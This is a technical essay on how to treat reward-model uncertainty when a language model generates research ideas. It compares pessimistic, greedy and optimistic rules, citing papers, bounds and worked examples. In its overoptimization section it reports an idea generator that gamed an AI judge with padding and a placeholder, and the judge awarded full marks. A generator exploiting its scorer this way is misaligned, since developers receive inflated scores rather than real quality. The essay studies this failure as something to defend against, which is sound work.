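# Pessimism versus optimism under reward uncertainty when optimizing for research ideas

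## Scoring research ideas with a learned model, and three ways to treat its uncertainty

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on past judgments or outcomes to score text. Reward models became a standard tool for training chat assistants, and some developers now apply them to research ideas. A language model, the idea generator, writes the ideas, and the reward model scores them. The developers then either keep the highest-scoring ideas or train the generator to produce more like them. They use a reward model because a language model can write hundreds of proposals in an afternoon, while testing a single one may take months.

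The score estimates an idea's true value, meaning how good the idea would prove if someone carried it out. Some estimates are much better supported than others. If a reward model was trained on ten thousand papers on image recognition and a handful on soil chemistry, it will score ideas in either field to two decimal places, even though its soil chemistry scores are based on very little data.

The designer must decide how to treat scores that might be badly wrong. Pessimism ranks ideas by a lower bound on their value, so uncertainty counts against an idea. Optimism ranks them by an upper bound, so uncertainty counts in the idea's favor. The plain-estimate rule, often called the greedy rule, uses the scores without adjustment. The three rules can each pick a different winner from the same short list of ideas.

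### From past ideas to new ones

The model learns from past ideas that have been labeled. Experts can rate the ideas directly. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two doctoral students and three language models each rate 2,000 ideas. Labels can also come from how published work fared. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 2.1 million papers to build about 720,000 pairs. Each pair matches two papers from the same field and period and marks the one with clearly more citations as better. Neither kind of label is the true value of an idea. A rating is an opinion formed before anyone has done the work, and citation counts exist only for ideas that someone thought worth pursuing and writing up.

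Next comes the fitting. With ratings, the model learns to predict the number. With pairs, a common method assumes that the chance of the first idea beating the second depends only on the gap between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two ideas with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind such methods, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every idea's score would leave the percentages unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is a matter of convention.

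The reward model can then steer the idea generator in two ways. Best-of-N sampling, as described in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), draws N candidates for the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. The second way is to train the generator with reinforcement learning. In a common version, the generator writes a group of ideas for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training step makes ideas that beat the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. Over many prompts, the generator shifts toward ideas that score well.

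The reward model usually stays fixed and gets no new data during the search for high-scoring ideas. Any errors in its scores therefore remain throughout the search, and the generator may produce ideas that score highly because of them.

### Overoptimization and the KL penalty

Overoptimization means pushing a learned score so far that it keeps rising while true value stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on ordinary chat prompts. Human labels in the required numbers would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model play the part of the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Then they optimized against the imitations. The "true" score rose at first and later fell, under reinforcement learning and best-of-N alike. For best-of-N the curve followed

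true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the starting model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from selection, and the second eventually eats it up.

This happens partly by luck. The top scorer among many candidates is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high. Suppose the score is true value plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, only half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate is real. Noise like this makes the gains smaller than they appear, but as Gao and Schulman's team note, it can never make true value fall. For true value to fall, the errors have to behave worse, for instance by growing large among unusual outputs. Huang and colleagues locate the problem there, in the tail of what the generator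 produces, which a larger N reaches further into.

An idea generator can exploit its reward model in ways specific to research ideas. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator against a language model that judged whether each idea matched the method of a real paper. The generator began to produce overlong ideas, irrelevant detail and vague generalities. In one case it wrote a placeholder instead of an idea. The judging model, which had access to the real paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, rated it a very good match to the abstract, and gave the output full marks.

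Gu and colleagues expected this kind of problem and added separate penalties for ideas that were unfaithful to the literature, unoriginal, infeasible, insignificant or incoherent. When they compared versions with and without the five penalties, the language model whose ratings had trained the reward model preferred the ideas produced with penalties in 69 of 76 pairs. This suggests that the learned score was a poor target by itself, though the comparison doesn't show idea quality peaking and then declining.

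The standard protection is the KL penalty, a charge on the generator for drifting away from the model it started from. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Instead of the average score alone, training maximizes

average score − τ × KL(new generator ‖ starting generator)

where τ sets the price of drift. The best solution has a simple form: multiply the starting generator's probability for each idea by e^(score/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With τ = 0.1, an idea that scores 0.1 higher than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. An idea that the starting generator would almost never have written therefore needs a very high score to become common.

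According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the statistical reason for penalizing drift is that the penalty keeps the generator near the region where the reward model had training data. The safe amount of drift depends on the amount of that data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived an upper bound on the achievable gain. The bound grows with the square root of the drift allowance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on data. On this account, each tenfold increase in data justifies only the same fixed increase in the drift allowance.

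But the penalty has limits. In the 2022 experiments, it worked much like stopping the training early, because the true score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty. Restricting the search to a smaller area also doesn't correct wrong scores inside that area. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection by calling KL control a "last-resort hedge".

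Another mismatch for research ideas is that the KL penalty depends on how improbable an idea is under the starting generator, not on how unfamiliar it is to the reward model. An idea that the generator rarely writes might still resemble thousands of labeled papers, and the penalty would apply even though the idea's score is reliable. Whether to treat the uncertainty of each score directly is a separate decision, and it requires specifying which uncertainty is meant.

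### Model uncertainty and outcome risk

A reward model's score for a research idea leaves two kinds of uncertainty. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty in the technical literature) is how far the score could be wrong because the model was trained on little like the idea. Outcome risk (aleatoric uncertainty) is the spread in how the idea may turn out that remains even if its average value is known. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the distinction with a coin that may be bent. A thousand tosses would give you a good estimate of how often it lands heads, but you still couldn't predict the next toss.

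Tong and colleagues give an example of model uncertainty. They trained a small reward model only on computer science papers, then tested it on pairs of physics papers, counting a pair as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders. It did so for 60.6% of pairs, compared with 74.1% for the same model trained on papers from all fields. Most of that gap presumably comes from missing physics data, which adding physics papers would fix.

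As an example of outcome risk, suppose a laboratory wants to screen a library of compounds for new antibiotics, and records of 2,000 earlier screens of the same design show that one in ten found something usable. The laboratory can use those records to estimate the average value of another such screen very closely, but it can't tell whether the next one will find anything, and 2,000 more records wouldn't make that any more predictable. Citation-based scores also involve outcome risk. Tong's group treat each year's citations as a random draw and define a paper's impact by the *expected* count, so two papers of equal impact can end up with very different citation counts.

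Arguments about pessimism and optimism tend to go wrong because people call both cases "risky". The antibiotic screen is a long shot, but a well-understood one, so its score hardly needs a margin and all three rules will leave it about the same. A modest, probably workable idea in a field missing from the training data has less variable outcomes, but its score could be off by a lot, so pessimism lowers it. A funder who can't tolerate failures may want to lower the antibiotic screen's score too, but the reason would be a dislike of variable results, and more data about the average doesn't make results less variable.

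Model uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would reduce, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that this depends on where the data come from. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden fact determines the labels in a second region. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the hidden fact, but one observation from the second reveals it. Similarly, training on another hundred thousand computer science papers may not make the score of a physics idea any less uncertain.

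The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes. A reward model that included the chemistry of each compound library might predict which screens succeed, and some of what had looked like luck would then be ignorance that more data could reduce.

### One formula with a sign

All three rules fit into one expression:

adjusted score = estimate + a/√n

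Here n is the amount of comparable data behind the estimate, and a is a number the designer chooses. The adjusted score is a pessimistic lower confidence bound (LCB) when a is negative, an optimistic upper confidence bound (UCB) when a is positive, and the plain estimate when a is zero. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used this family to compare the rules on equal terms, in a setting where each option has its own list of past results.

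The 1/√n comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages. When someone averages n independent observations, the ones that come out too high partly cancel the ones that come out too low. The cancellation improves as n grows, but slowly: halving the likely error takes four times the data. For observations between 0 and 1, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give it in this form:

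|average − true mean| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ

Here δ is the chance of error the designer will tolerate. Factoring out √n leaves a = √(ln(2/δ)/2), which is about 1.36 for 95% confidence. If the guarantee has to hold for several ideas at once, a rises to about 1.55 for three ideas and 2.30 for a thousand. A generator that produces many candidates therefore needs somewhat wider margins.

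Now take three ideas on a scale from 0 to 1, with a = 0.5 in either direction. This value is illustrative and keeps the arithmetic easy. It also has some basis, since 0.5/√n is the largest standard error that an average of n such observations can have, but it falls well short of a 95% guarantee.

| Idea | Estimate | n | Margin (0.5/√n) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (conventional) | 0.62 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
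| B | 0.65 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| C (unconventional) | 0.55 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Pessimism selects A, which has the highest lower bound, 0.57. The plain-estimate rule selects B, which has the highest estimate, 0.65. Optimism selects C, which has the worst estimate of the three, because four observations can't rule out that it is excellent, though they can't rule out that it is poor either.

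B ranks first for any a between −0.30 and about +0.33. Below that range A ranks first, and above it C does. A slightly pessimistic rule and a slightly optimistic one would therefore both choose B, and the rules disagree only when the margin is large enough to change the ranking. Using the 95% value of 1.36 changes none of the three choices, but it shows how little is known about C, whose bounds become −0.13 and 1.23, wider than the scale.

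### Where n comes from

Of the terms in the formula, the count n applies least literally to research ideas. In the setting that Xiao and colleagues studied, n is the number of past results for an option, but a newly written idea has none. Liu and colleagues draw the same contrast between classical ranking, which compares a fixed set of items, and reward models, which have to score text that did not exist when the training data were collected. When a neural reward model returns 0.55 for idea C, we cannot tell from that score whether the training data contained four similar ideas or four thousand.

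For simple models that score an idea by a weighted sum of its features, statistical theory gives a good substitute: a margin that widens as the idea's mix of features becomes less like those common in the training data. For large neural networks, we can only approximate this calculation.

What counts as comparable data depends on how well a given model carries lessons from one field to another, so counting the labeled papers in an idea's field would not be enough either. In a second series of models that Tong and colleagues tested, a model with 3 billion parameters was about seven percentage points less accurate on physics when trained on computer science alone than when trained on all fields. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the drop was 0.3 points. Neither model had seen any labeled physics papers in the computer-science training, so using that count as n would have made the margin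 infinite for both, which is plainly wrong for the larger model.

A common workaround is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement about an idea as the margin. Young proves that this can fail in two ways. Under some training conditions, the models converge on the same answer, so the disagreement vanishes while the real uncertainty remains. Under others, the disagreement mostly reflects each network's random starting weights. If the models happened to agree about idea C, its margin would shrink to almost nothing, its upper bound would drop from 0.80 to about 0.55, and an optimistic designer would choose B.

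## The case for pessimism: rank ideas by the lowest value they might plausibly have

The luck that inflates a winning score is most harmful when some options have little data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows why with a bandit, the simplest standard model of choice under uncertainty. A bandit is a fixed list of options, each with an unknown average payoff and some number of past results. Suppose every option's true average is zero. Each observed average is as likely to be too high as too low, but averages of one or two results vary much more than averages of a hundred. The highest observed average therefore probably belongs to an option that someone tried only once or twice. The errors don't cancel out, because the choice depends on the same data that produced them.

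*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while its rivals give 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose the data contain 100 results for the better option and one for each of ten rivals. There is a 94% chance that at least one rival succeeded on its only trial. That rival has an average of 1.0, so the plain-estimate rule selects it, even though its expected reward is 0.25 and the better option's is 0.5.

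The pessimistic rule subtracts a margin from each option's estimated value before ranking them. At 95% confidence across all eleven options, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.17 for the good option and 1.74 for each rival. Even a rival that succeeded has a lower bound of −0.74, so the good option ranks first with a lower bound of 0.33.

More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix the plain-estimate rule. For every dataset size of 500 or more, Rashidinejad's team can construct a problem in which the best option makes up more than 90% of the data and the rule still loses almost 0.3 on average.

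*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) argues that in most real problems, bad options vastly outnumber good ones and there is too little data to be sure about most of them, so some bad options will have estimates high enough to be chosen. Research ideas seem to fit both conditions. Most of the proposals a language model could write aren't worth a year of anyone's time, and for most of them, nobody has tried anything similar.

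Buckman's team also prove that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option is not underestimated, whereas a single large overestimate anywhere on the list can determine which idea is chosen. Pessimism produces more underestimates but fewer overestimates, a trade-off that becomes more favorable as the list of generated ideas grows.

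### What a lower bound guarantees

The guarantee takes one line to derive. Write r(i) for the true value of idea i, r̂(i) for its estimate and b(i) for its margin, and assume that every estimate is within its margin of the truth. Let p be the idea that pessimism picks and g the best idea on the list. Then

r(p) ≥ r̂(p) − b(p) ≥ r̂(g) − b(g) ≥ r(g) − 2b(g)

The first step holds because the true value of p can't be below its lower bound, the second because p has the highest lower bound on the list, and the third because the estimate for g is too low by at most b(g). The regret, r(g) − r(p), is therefore at most twice the margin on the best idea. The margins on the other ideas don't affect this bound, as long as they are wide enough to cover the errors. The bound would be the same even if the list contained a million ideas that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

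Jin and colleagues prove the same result for problems with many successive choices. They also show that, when values are a weighted sum of known features, no other method using the same data can improve on pessimism's worst case by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

Similar algebra covers the other two rules. If the designer subtracts k times the margin, then k = 1 is pessimism, k = 0 is the plain estimate, k = −1 is optimism, and

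regret ≤ (1 + k) × b(best idea) + (1 − k) × b(chosen idea)

Under the plain-estimate rule, the bound is the sum of the two margins, and under optimism it is twice the margin on the chosen idea. Both rules can choose an idea with a very large margin, so neither bound is much use when the list includes poorly understood ideas. Buckman and colleagues derive a version of this trade-off for k between 0 and 1 and note that the best k is generally between those extremes, which supports some pessimism more strongly than full pessimism.

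If the true values of ideas A, B and C lie within the bounds in the earlier table, choosing A falls short of the best idea by at most 0.23, which happens if A is worth 0.57 and C is worth 0.80. The largest possible shortfall is 0.25 for B and 0.45 for C. On this list, the pessimistic choice, A, therefore also has the smallest worst-case regret, though B comes close.

The size of the margin depends on how much of the data concerns the best option. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if there are N past results and one in C* of them concerns the best option, the regret is at most about √(C*/N), apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 results and 1% of them on the best option, the bound is 0.1. With only one result on the best option, the bound is 1, which is the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. The pessimistic choice is still guaranteed to be nearly as good as any option the data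 cover well, but that may be little comfort to someone hoping for an unconventional direction.

If more than half of the results concern the best option, a designer does far better by picking the option with the most results than by using the lower bound. The expected regret of the most-results rule falls exponentially with N, while the guarantee for the lower bound improves only with √N. A very large penalty turns the pessimistic rule into the most-results rule, but Rashidinejad's team prove that no single penalty is right both when most results concern the best option and when they don't. However, anyone who believed that most past research had already gone into the best direction would have little use for an idea generator.

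### Training the score to come out low

A neural network doesn't produce a margin for each option, so designers can't apply the rule to it directly. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) avoid the need for a margin by training the network to give low estimates where there is little data.

Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed record of earlier actions and rewards. A network estimates Q, the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, and the policy favors actions with high Q. Ordinary training compares each estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next action. That next action may be missing from the record. If the network overestimates its value, the error enters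 the target and spreads to the estimates for earlier actions. New trials would correct the estimate, because the policy would take the overrated action and receive less reward than predicted, but offline training has no new trials.

Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the usual training loss:

α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

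Training minimizes this total. The squared term does the ordinary fitting. The first average pushes Q down on the actions that the policy favors, which are the most likely to be overrated. The second average has a minus sign, so it pushes Q up on the actions in the record. The two pushes cancel for any action that is as frequent under the policy as in the record, and α sets their strength. One variant replaces the first average with a soft maximum over all actions, which pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current estimates.

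For research ideas the calculation is simpler, because an idea is a single choice with a single score, and the target is just the recorded label. If the model could fit each kind of idea separately, the loss would be smallest at

adjusted score = average label − α × (share of the generator's output ÷ share of the data − 1)

Suppose α is 0.02. A kind of idea that makes up 10% of the generator's output but only 1% of the labeled data loses 0.18, while one that makes up 20% of the output and 40% of the data gains 0.01. If the generator shifts further toward the first kind, the deduction grows and eventually outweighs the high labels that made that kind attractive.

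Kumar's team prove that, with the downward push alone and a large enough α, Q is below the true value for every action. Adding the upward push weakens this guarantee. Estimates for some recorded actions may then be too high, and the lower bound holds only for the policy's average value. They still favor using both pushes because this underestimates less. But a funder who will carry out one idea needs a bound for that idea, which using both pushes doesn't provide.

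On benchmark tasks with complicated mixtures of data, the resulting policies often earned two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods. However, the approach is known to have a fault, which is that it can be too pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this excess pessimism by learning from whole recorded sequences instead of one step at a time. Their policies outperformed those from single-step methods on a standard benchmark, and Kim and Oh prove that their method performs at least as well as the policy that produced the data.

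### Designing objects against a conservative score

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies the same technique to designing physical objects, which is the closest technical parallel to generating research ideas. The task is to find a protein, a material or a robot body that performs well, using only a dataset of past designs and their measured performance. The obvious method is to train a network to predict performance, then alter a design step by step to raise the prediction. This method is prone to overoptimization. When Trabucco's team used it to design the body of a simulated walking robot, the result scored 0.293, about half the 0.565 scored by the best design already in the dataset.

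Their conservative version changes the training. The researchers take designs from the file and improve them for 50 steps against the current network, which yields designs with high predicted performance whether or not they are good. The training loss pushes the predictions for these designs down, pushes those for designs in the file up, and fits the measured performance as usual. After training, the search starts from the best design in the file and again takes 50 steps, so it stays within the region where training has lowered the scores.

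If the push is too strong, the designs in the file outrank all the new ones and the search never moves beyond them, but if it is too weak, the overestimates return. The researchers can't test a few designs to find the right strength, because the setting allows no new results to be collected. They instead limit how far the average prediction for the new designs may exceed the average for the file, using one limit for all tasks with continuous designs and another for all those with discrete designs.

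Across seven tasks, the conservative models had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for an ordinary network. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. The gains were clearest on tasks with many parameters, such as the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller. Pessimism did not help when the task was to design a DNA sequence only eight letters long, where the conservative model scored 0.945 and the ordinary network 0.977.

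To do the same for research ideas, a developer would let the generator optimize against the current reward model for a while, collect the highest-scoring ideas, train the reward model to score them lower relative to the labeled papers, and repeat. This would probably deal with the placeholders and padding that Salimi's team found. But the procedure lowers the score of whatever the generator finds without checking its quality, so it also penalizes new ideas that deserve their high scores.

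### Why best-of-N gets worse with more samples

A designer can also leave the reward model and the generator as they are and change only how to choose among samples. Huang and colleagues analyze this case, measuring the reward model's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error over the generator's outputs. Because ε is an average, it can be small even when the errors on rare outputs are huge. For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward model gives a 1 to one worthless output in 10,000 and scores all the others correctly. The average squared error is then 1/10,000, so ε is only 0.01.

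Best-of-N with N = 10 will almost never draw such an output. With N = 10,000 it will draw at least one 63% of the time, and full marks will usually be enough to win. The bound that Huang's team prove for best-of-N has a term for each side of this. Leaving out constants, it is

regret ≤ C × log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

The coverage coefficient C measures how rarely the generator writes outputs as good as the target. If the target is a single idea, C is 1 divided by the probability that the generator writes it, so a large C means poor coverage. As N grows, the first term shrinks, because a larger sample is more likely to include something good, but the second term grows without limit. Even with the ideal N, the regret can be on the order of ε^(2/3), or about 0.05 in this example, whereas a better method could reduce it to the order of ε. In practice, the ideal N is unknown and can differ from prompt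 to prompt.

Huang's team propose a method they call inference-time pessimism. In place of the top scorer, it returns a random output, with probabilities that favor high scores only moderately. The probability of returning an output is

its probability under the generator × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

Here β sets the degree of pessimism, and the method picks λ so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exact solution to maximizing the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of drift based on the squared relative change in each output's probability. The formula resembles the one for the KL penalty, but with a linear function in place of the exponential. At β = 0.1 and with scores between 0 and 1, the method can multiply an idea's probability by at most 11. An idea that the generator writes once in a million samples therefore has at most an 11 in a million chance,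 however high its score. With a KL penalty at the same β, the probability of an idea scoring 1 relative to that of an idea scoring 0 increases by a factor of about 22,000.

The method first draws N outputs and calculates λ from their scores. It then uses rejection sampling, going through outputs one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returning the first one accepted. Increasing N brings the result closer to the formula without pushing the choice further into the tail, so the guarantee doesn't get worse.

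The experiments support this where the reward model was weak. Huang's team tested a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and drew 8,192 samples per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than the starting model, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With the two best reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12% to 13%. In many comparisons on this and two other tasks, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant, even though the researchers had picked the best β for the pessimistic method.

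### A limit that applies to every rule

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret for any method that works only from the generator's samples and a fixed reward model's scores. Whatever the method, there is some combination of true values and reward model for which its regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

The result applies when C is 16 or more. For a single best idea, C is again 1 divided by the probability that the generator writes it. With an ε of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 if the generator writes the idea once in 16 samples, and 0.10, a tenth of the scale, if it writes the idea once in 1,600 samples.

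A reward model with an ε of 0.01 could be wrong by as much as 0.40 about an idea that turns up once in 1,600 samples, because such a rare idea hardly affects the average error. This bound on the error rises tenfold only when an idea becomes a hundred times rarer. But it is still largest for the ideas that a language model seldom writes, and those are often the ones a research funder can't get elsewhere.

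This bound is a worst case. Some reward model with that average error would make the method do this badly, but a real reward model may be quite accurate about a particular rare idea, especially if the idea resembles many labeled papers. The bound also applies equally to optimism, pessimism and the plain estimate. The argument for pessimism is that inference-time pessimism matches the bound up to a constant factor, and best-of-N in general doesn't. To match it, however, the designer has to set β to about ε/√C, and neither ε nor C is known for research ideas.

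### Subtracting unfamiliarity from the score

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies pessimism to each output separately. Some exploration methods train a small network to predict a fixed quantity in familiar situations, then add its prediction error as a bonus, because large errors mark unfamiliar situations. Yu, Wu and Block subtract the error instead of adding it.

Their predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes when scoring a text. The predictor trains on ordinary responses from the language model and needs no labels. Its error is small on typical responses and larger on unusual ones. The adjusted score is the reward model's score minus λ times that error, where this λ is a weight. The method returns the response with the highest adjusted score.

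The researchers trained the predictor on GSM8K and tested it on three sets of problems, including MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers reasoning outside mathematics. A small Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512. "Typicality alone" means the method ignored the reward model's score and picked the answer with the smallest prediction error.

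| Problems | Reward model alone | Typicality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3%, then fell by almost eight percentage points by N = 512 because of overoptimization. The deduction more than made up for that loss. On a problem about laundry, for example, the answer the reward model ranked highest out of 1,000 was long and neatly organized, but it was wrong and ignored the required format. The deduction moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, the deduction moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first.

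But most of the improvement came from typicality. On GSM8K, adding the reward model's score gained only 0.8 points over typicality alone. On the other two sets, adding the score lowered accuracy, halving it on BigBench-Hard. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's judgments being unreliable on problems so unlike its training data. That supports distrusting the score there, but it also means that the experiments are mainly evidence for choosing typical answers.

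Typical answers do well on such problems because each problem has one right answer, and a model that can solve it will often reach that answer by similar steps. Wrong answers arise in many different ways, so picking a typical answer works a little like taking a majority vote.

Research has no single right answer for typical outputs to converge on. If someone asks a language model for 512 ideas about battery chemistry, the most typical one is probably one that every battery group has already considered. It may be sound, but it has little value as a new idea. I expect the deduction to be useful here only because it could remove outputs that are unusual because they are broken, such as placeholders or text that ignores the instructions. A designer could get that benefit by discarding the most extreme outputs and ranking the rest by score, without deducting points from ideas that are merely uncommon.

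### Estimating how wrong a score might be

All of this depends on a measure of uncertainty, and the candidates measure different things. Where values are a weighted sum of features, Jin and colleagues use an exact formula:

margin = β × √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

The vector φ lists the idea's features, and the matrix Λ adds up φφᵀ over the labeled ideas, plus a small constant term. If the only feature is the idea's field, the margin is β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of labeled ideas in the field. With more features, the margin depends on how familiar their combination is. A designer could use a neural network's internal features as φ, but the network learned those features from the same labels. If they don't capture what makes an idea unusual, the formula will give the idea the small margin of a familiar one.

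The ensemble workaround is to train several reward models and use either their lowest score or their average score minus some multiple of the spread. Across the seven design tasks from Trabucco's team, taking an ensemble's lowest prediction scored 0.829 on average, no better than the 0.852 from taking the mean. Both beat a single network's 0.750 but fell well short of the conservative model's 0.985.

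*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of errors but don't eliminate it, because the members share some of their errors. Adding more members doesn't fix this. The problem is serious for research ideas. If every member learns from citation counts, they may all overrate ideas that use fashionable vocabulary, and because they agree, the margin for uncertainty will be too small for those ideas.

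Feature-prediction error needs only one reward model and takes about as much compute as scoring the output a second time. How well it works depends heavily on which features the predictor has to predict. At the same penalty strength, Yu's team got 81.0% on GSM8K with the reward model's own features and 74.9% with those of a randomly initialized network. Their larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones on the training task but produced slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they could reproduce unusual features too, which made unusual outputs harder to detect. Even a good detector measures only how unfamiliar an output looks, and the reward model may score a strange-looking idea correctly or badly misjudge one that looks ordinary.

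Distance from the data or from the starting generator is the easiest of these to compute and the least informative. Buckman and colleagues prove that penalizing distance is equivalent to penalizing uncertainty while assuming the greatest possible uncertainty about every departure from the data. The penalty also stays the same as data accumulate, so such a method may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. In their experiments on a small grid world, methods that used real uncertainty estimates approached the best possible performance as the dataset grew, while distance-based methods leveled off below it. In 2020 they thought nothing better than distance was available for neural networks. Ensembles and prediction errors are attempts to do better, but neither has the guarantee that exists for the simple bandit.

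### Charging for drift or for each idea

The KL penalty belongs with the distance-based methods because it ignores how reliable the reward model is for a given kind of idea. Chi-squared regularization limits rare outputs more strictly but ignores this too. Yu and colleagues criticize it as too conservative because it holds back every rare output equally, including those with sound scores.

Huang and colleagues give other reasons to prefer chi-squared regularization to the KL penalty. They point to a proof that, in some cases, no KL penalty coefficient achieves the guarantee that chi-squared regularization gives. Chi-squared regularization also needs far fewer samples. With a coefficient of 0.1, rejection sampling can take on the order of 22,000 samples under the KL formula, compared with roughly ten times a logarithmic factor under the chi-squared one.

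Penalizing each output for uncertainty about its score can distinguish between ideas that a penalty for drift treats alike. Suppose a generator seldom proposes either of two ideas, a new use for a common statistical test and a new theory of memory. If the labeled data contain thousands of papers on the statistical test and nothing like the theory, a penalty based on a good uncertainty estimate would barely change the first idea's score but would greatly lower the second's. The generator could then propose the first idea much more often with little penalty.

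PET, or pessimistic reward fine-tuning, is a 2025 method that relies entirely on this kind of protection. It fine-tunes the reward model to give pessimistic scores, then trains the generator against those scores with no KL penalty. The generator is therefore no longer penalized for producing rare ideas that the reward model scores reliably. But if the pessimistic score is still too high for some kind of idea, nothing else stops the generator from producing more of it.

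## The case for optimism: rank ideas by the highest value they might plausibly have

The argument for pessimism depends on the choice being final, so that no later result can correct a wrong score. If the designer instead carries out the chosen idea, adds the result to the data, and chooses again, overestimates do much less damage, because a disappointing result lowers the overrated idea's score. Underestimates become the bigger problem, because nobody carries out an idea with a low score, so no result corrects the score.

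Suppose a designer chooses between two lines of research every round. The first always returns 0.5. The second returns 1 three quarters of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.75, but the designer doesn't know this yet. Under the plain-estimate rule, the designer tries the second line once. One time in four it fails, its estimate drops to zero, and the designer never tries it again, which loses an average of 0.25 in every later round. A pessimistic designer does worse. With the 95% margin of 1.36/√n, the second line's lower bound is −0.36 even if the first trial succeeds, so the designer always returns to the first line and stays there.

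Under optimism, the second line still has an upper bound of 1.36 after one failure, so the designer tries it again. The bound can't drop below 0.5 before the eighth trial, and then only if all eight trials fail, which has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of happening. If the second line had been poor, the same trials would have lowered its bound and the designer would have moved on.

### The UCB rule and its regret

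The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced the basic upper confidence bound (UCB) rule in 1985. In every round, the designer chooses the option with the highest upper bound, estimate + a/√n, then observes the result and updates that option's estimate and count n. Many versions also let a grow slowly with the number of rounds, so that the designer eventually retries an option that has gone untried for a long time.

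The regret argument starts from the earlier bound for optimism, which is twice the margin on the chosen option. That margin may be enormous, but when results come back, the next result is about the chosen option and shrinks its margin.

An option that is worse than the best by Δ can therefore win only while 2a/√n is at least Δ, which means while n is at most 4a²/Δ². With a = 0.5, an option that is 0.3 worse than the best can have at most 11 results behind it the last time the rule picks it. Options that are only slightly worse last longer, but each round spent on them costs little. Adding up the costs for K options over T rounds, and leaving out the first trial of each, gives

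average regret per round ≤ 4a × √(K/T)

As T grows, this falls toward zero. The plain-estimate rule has no such guarantee, because one unlucky result can make it permanently stop choosing the best option.

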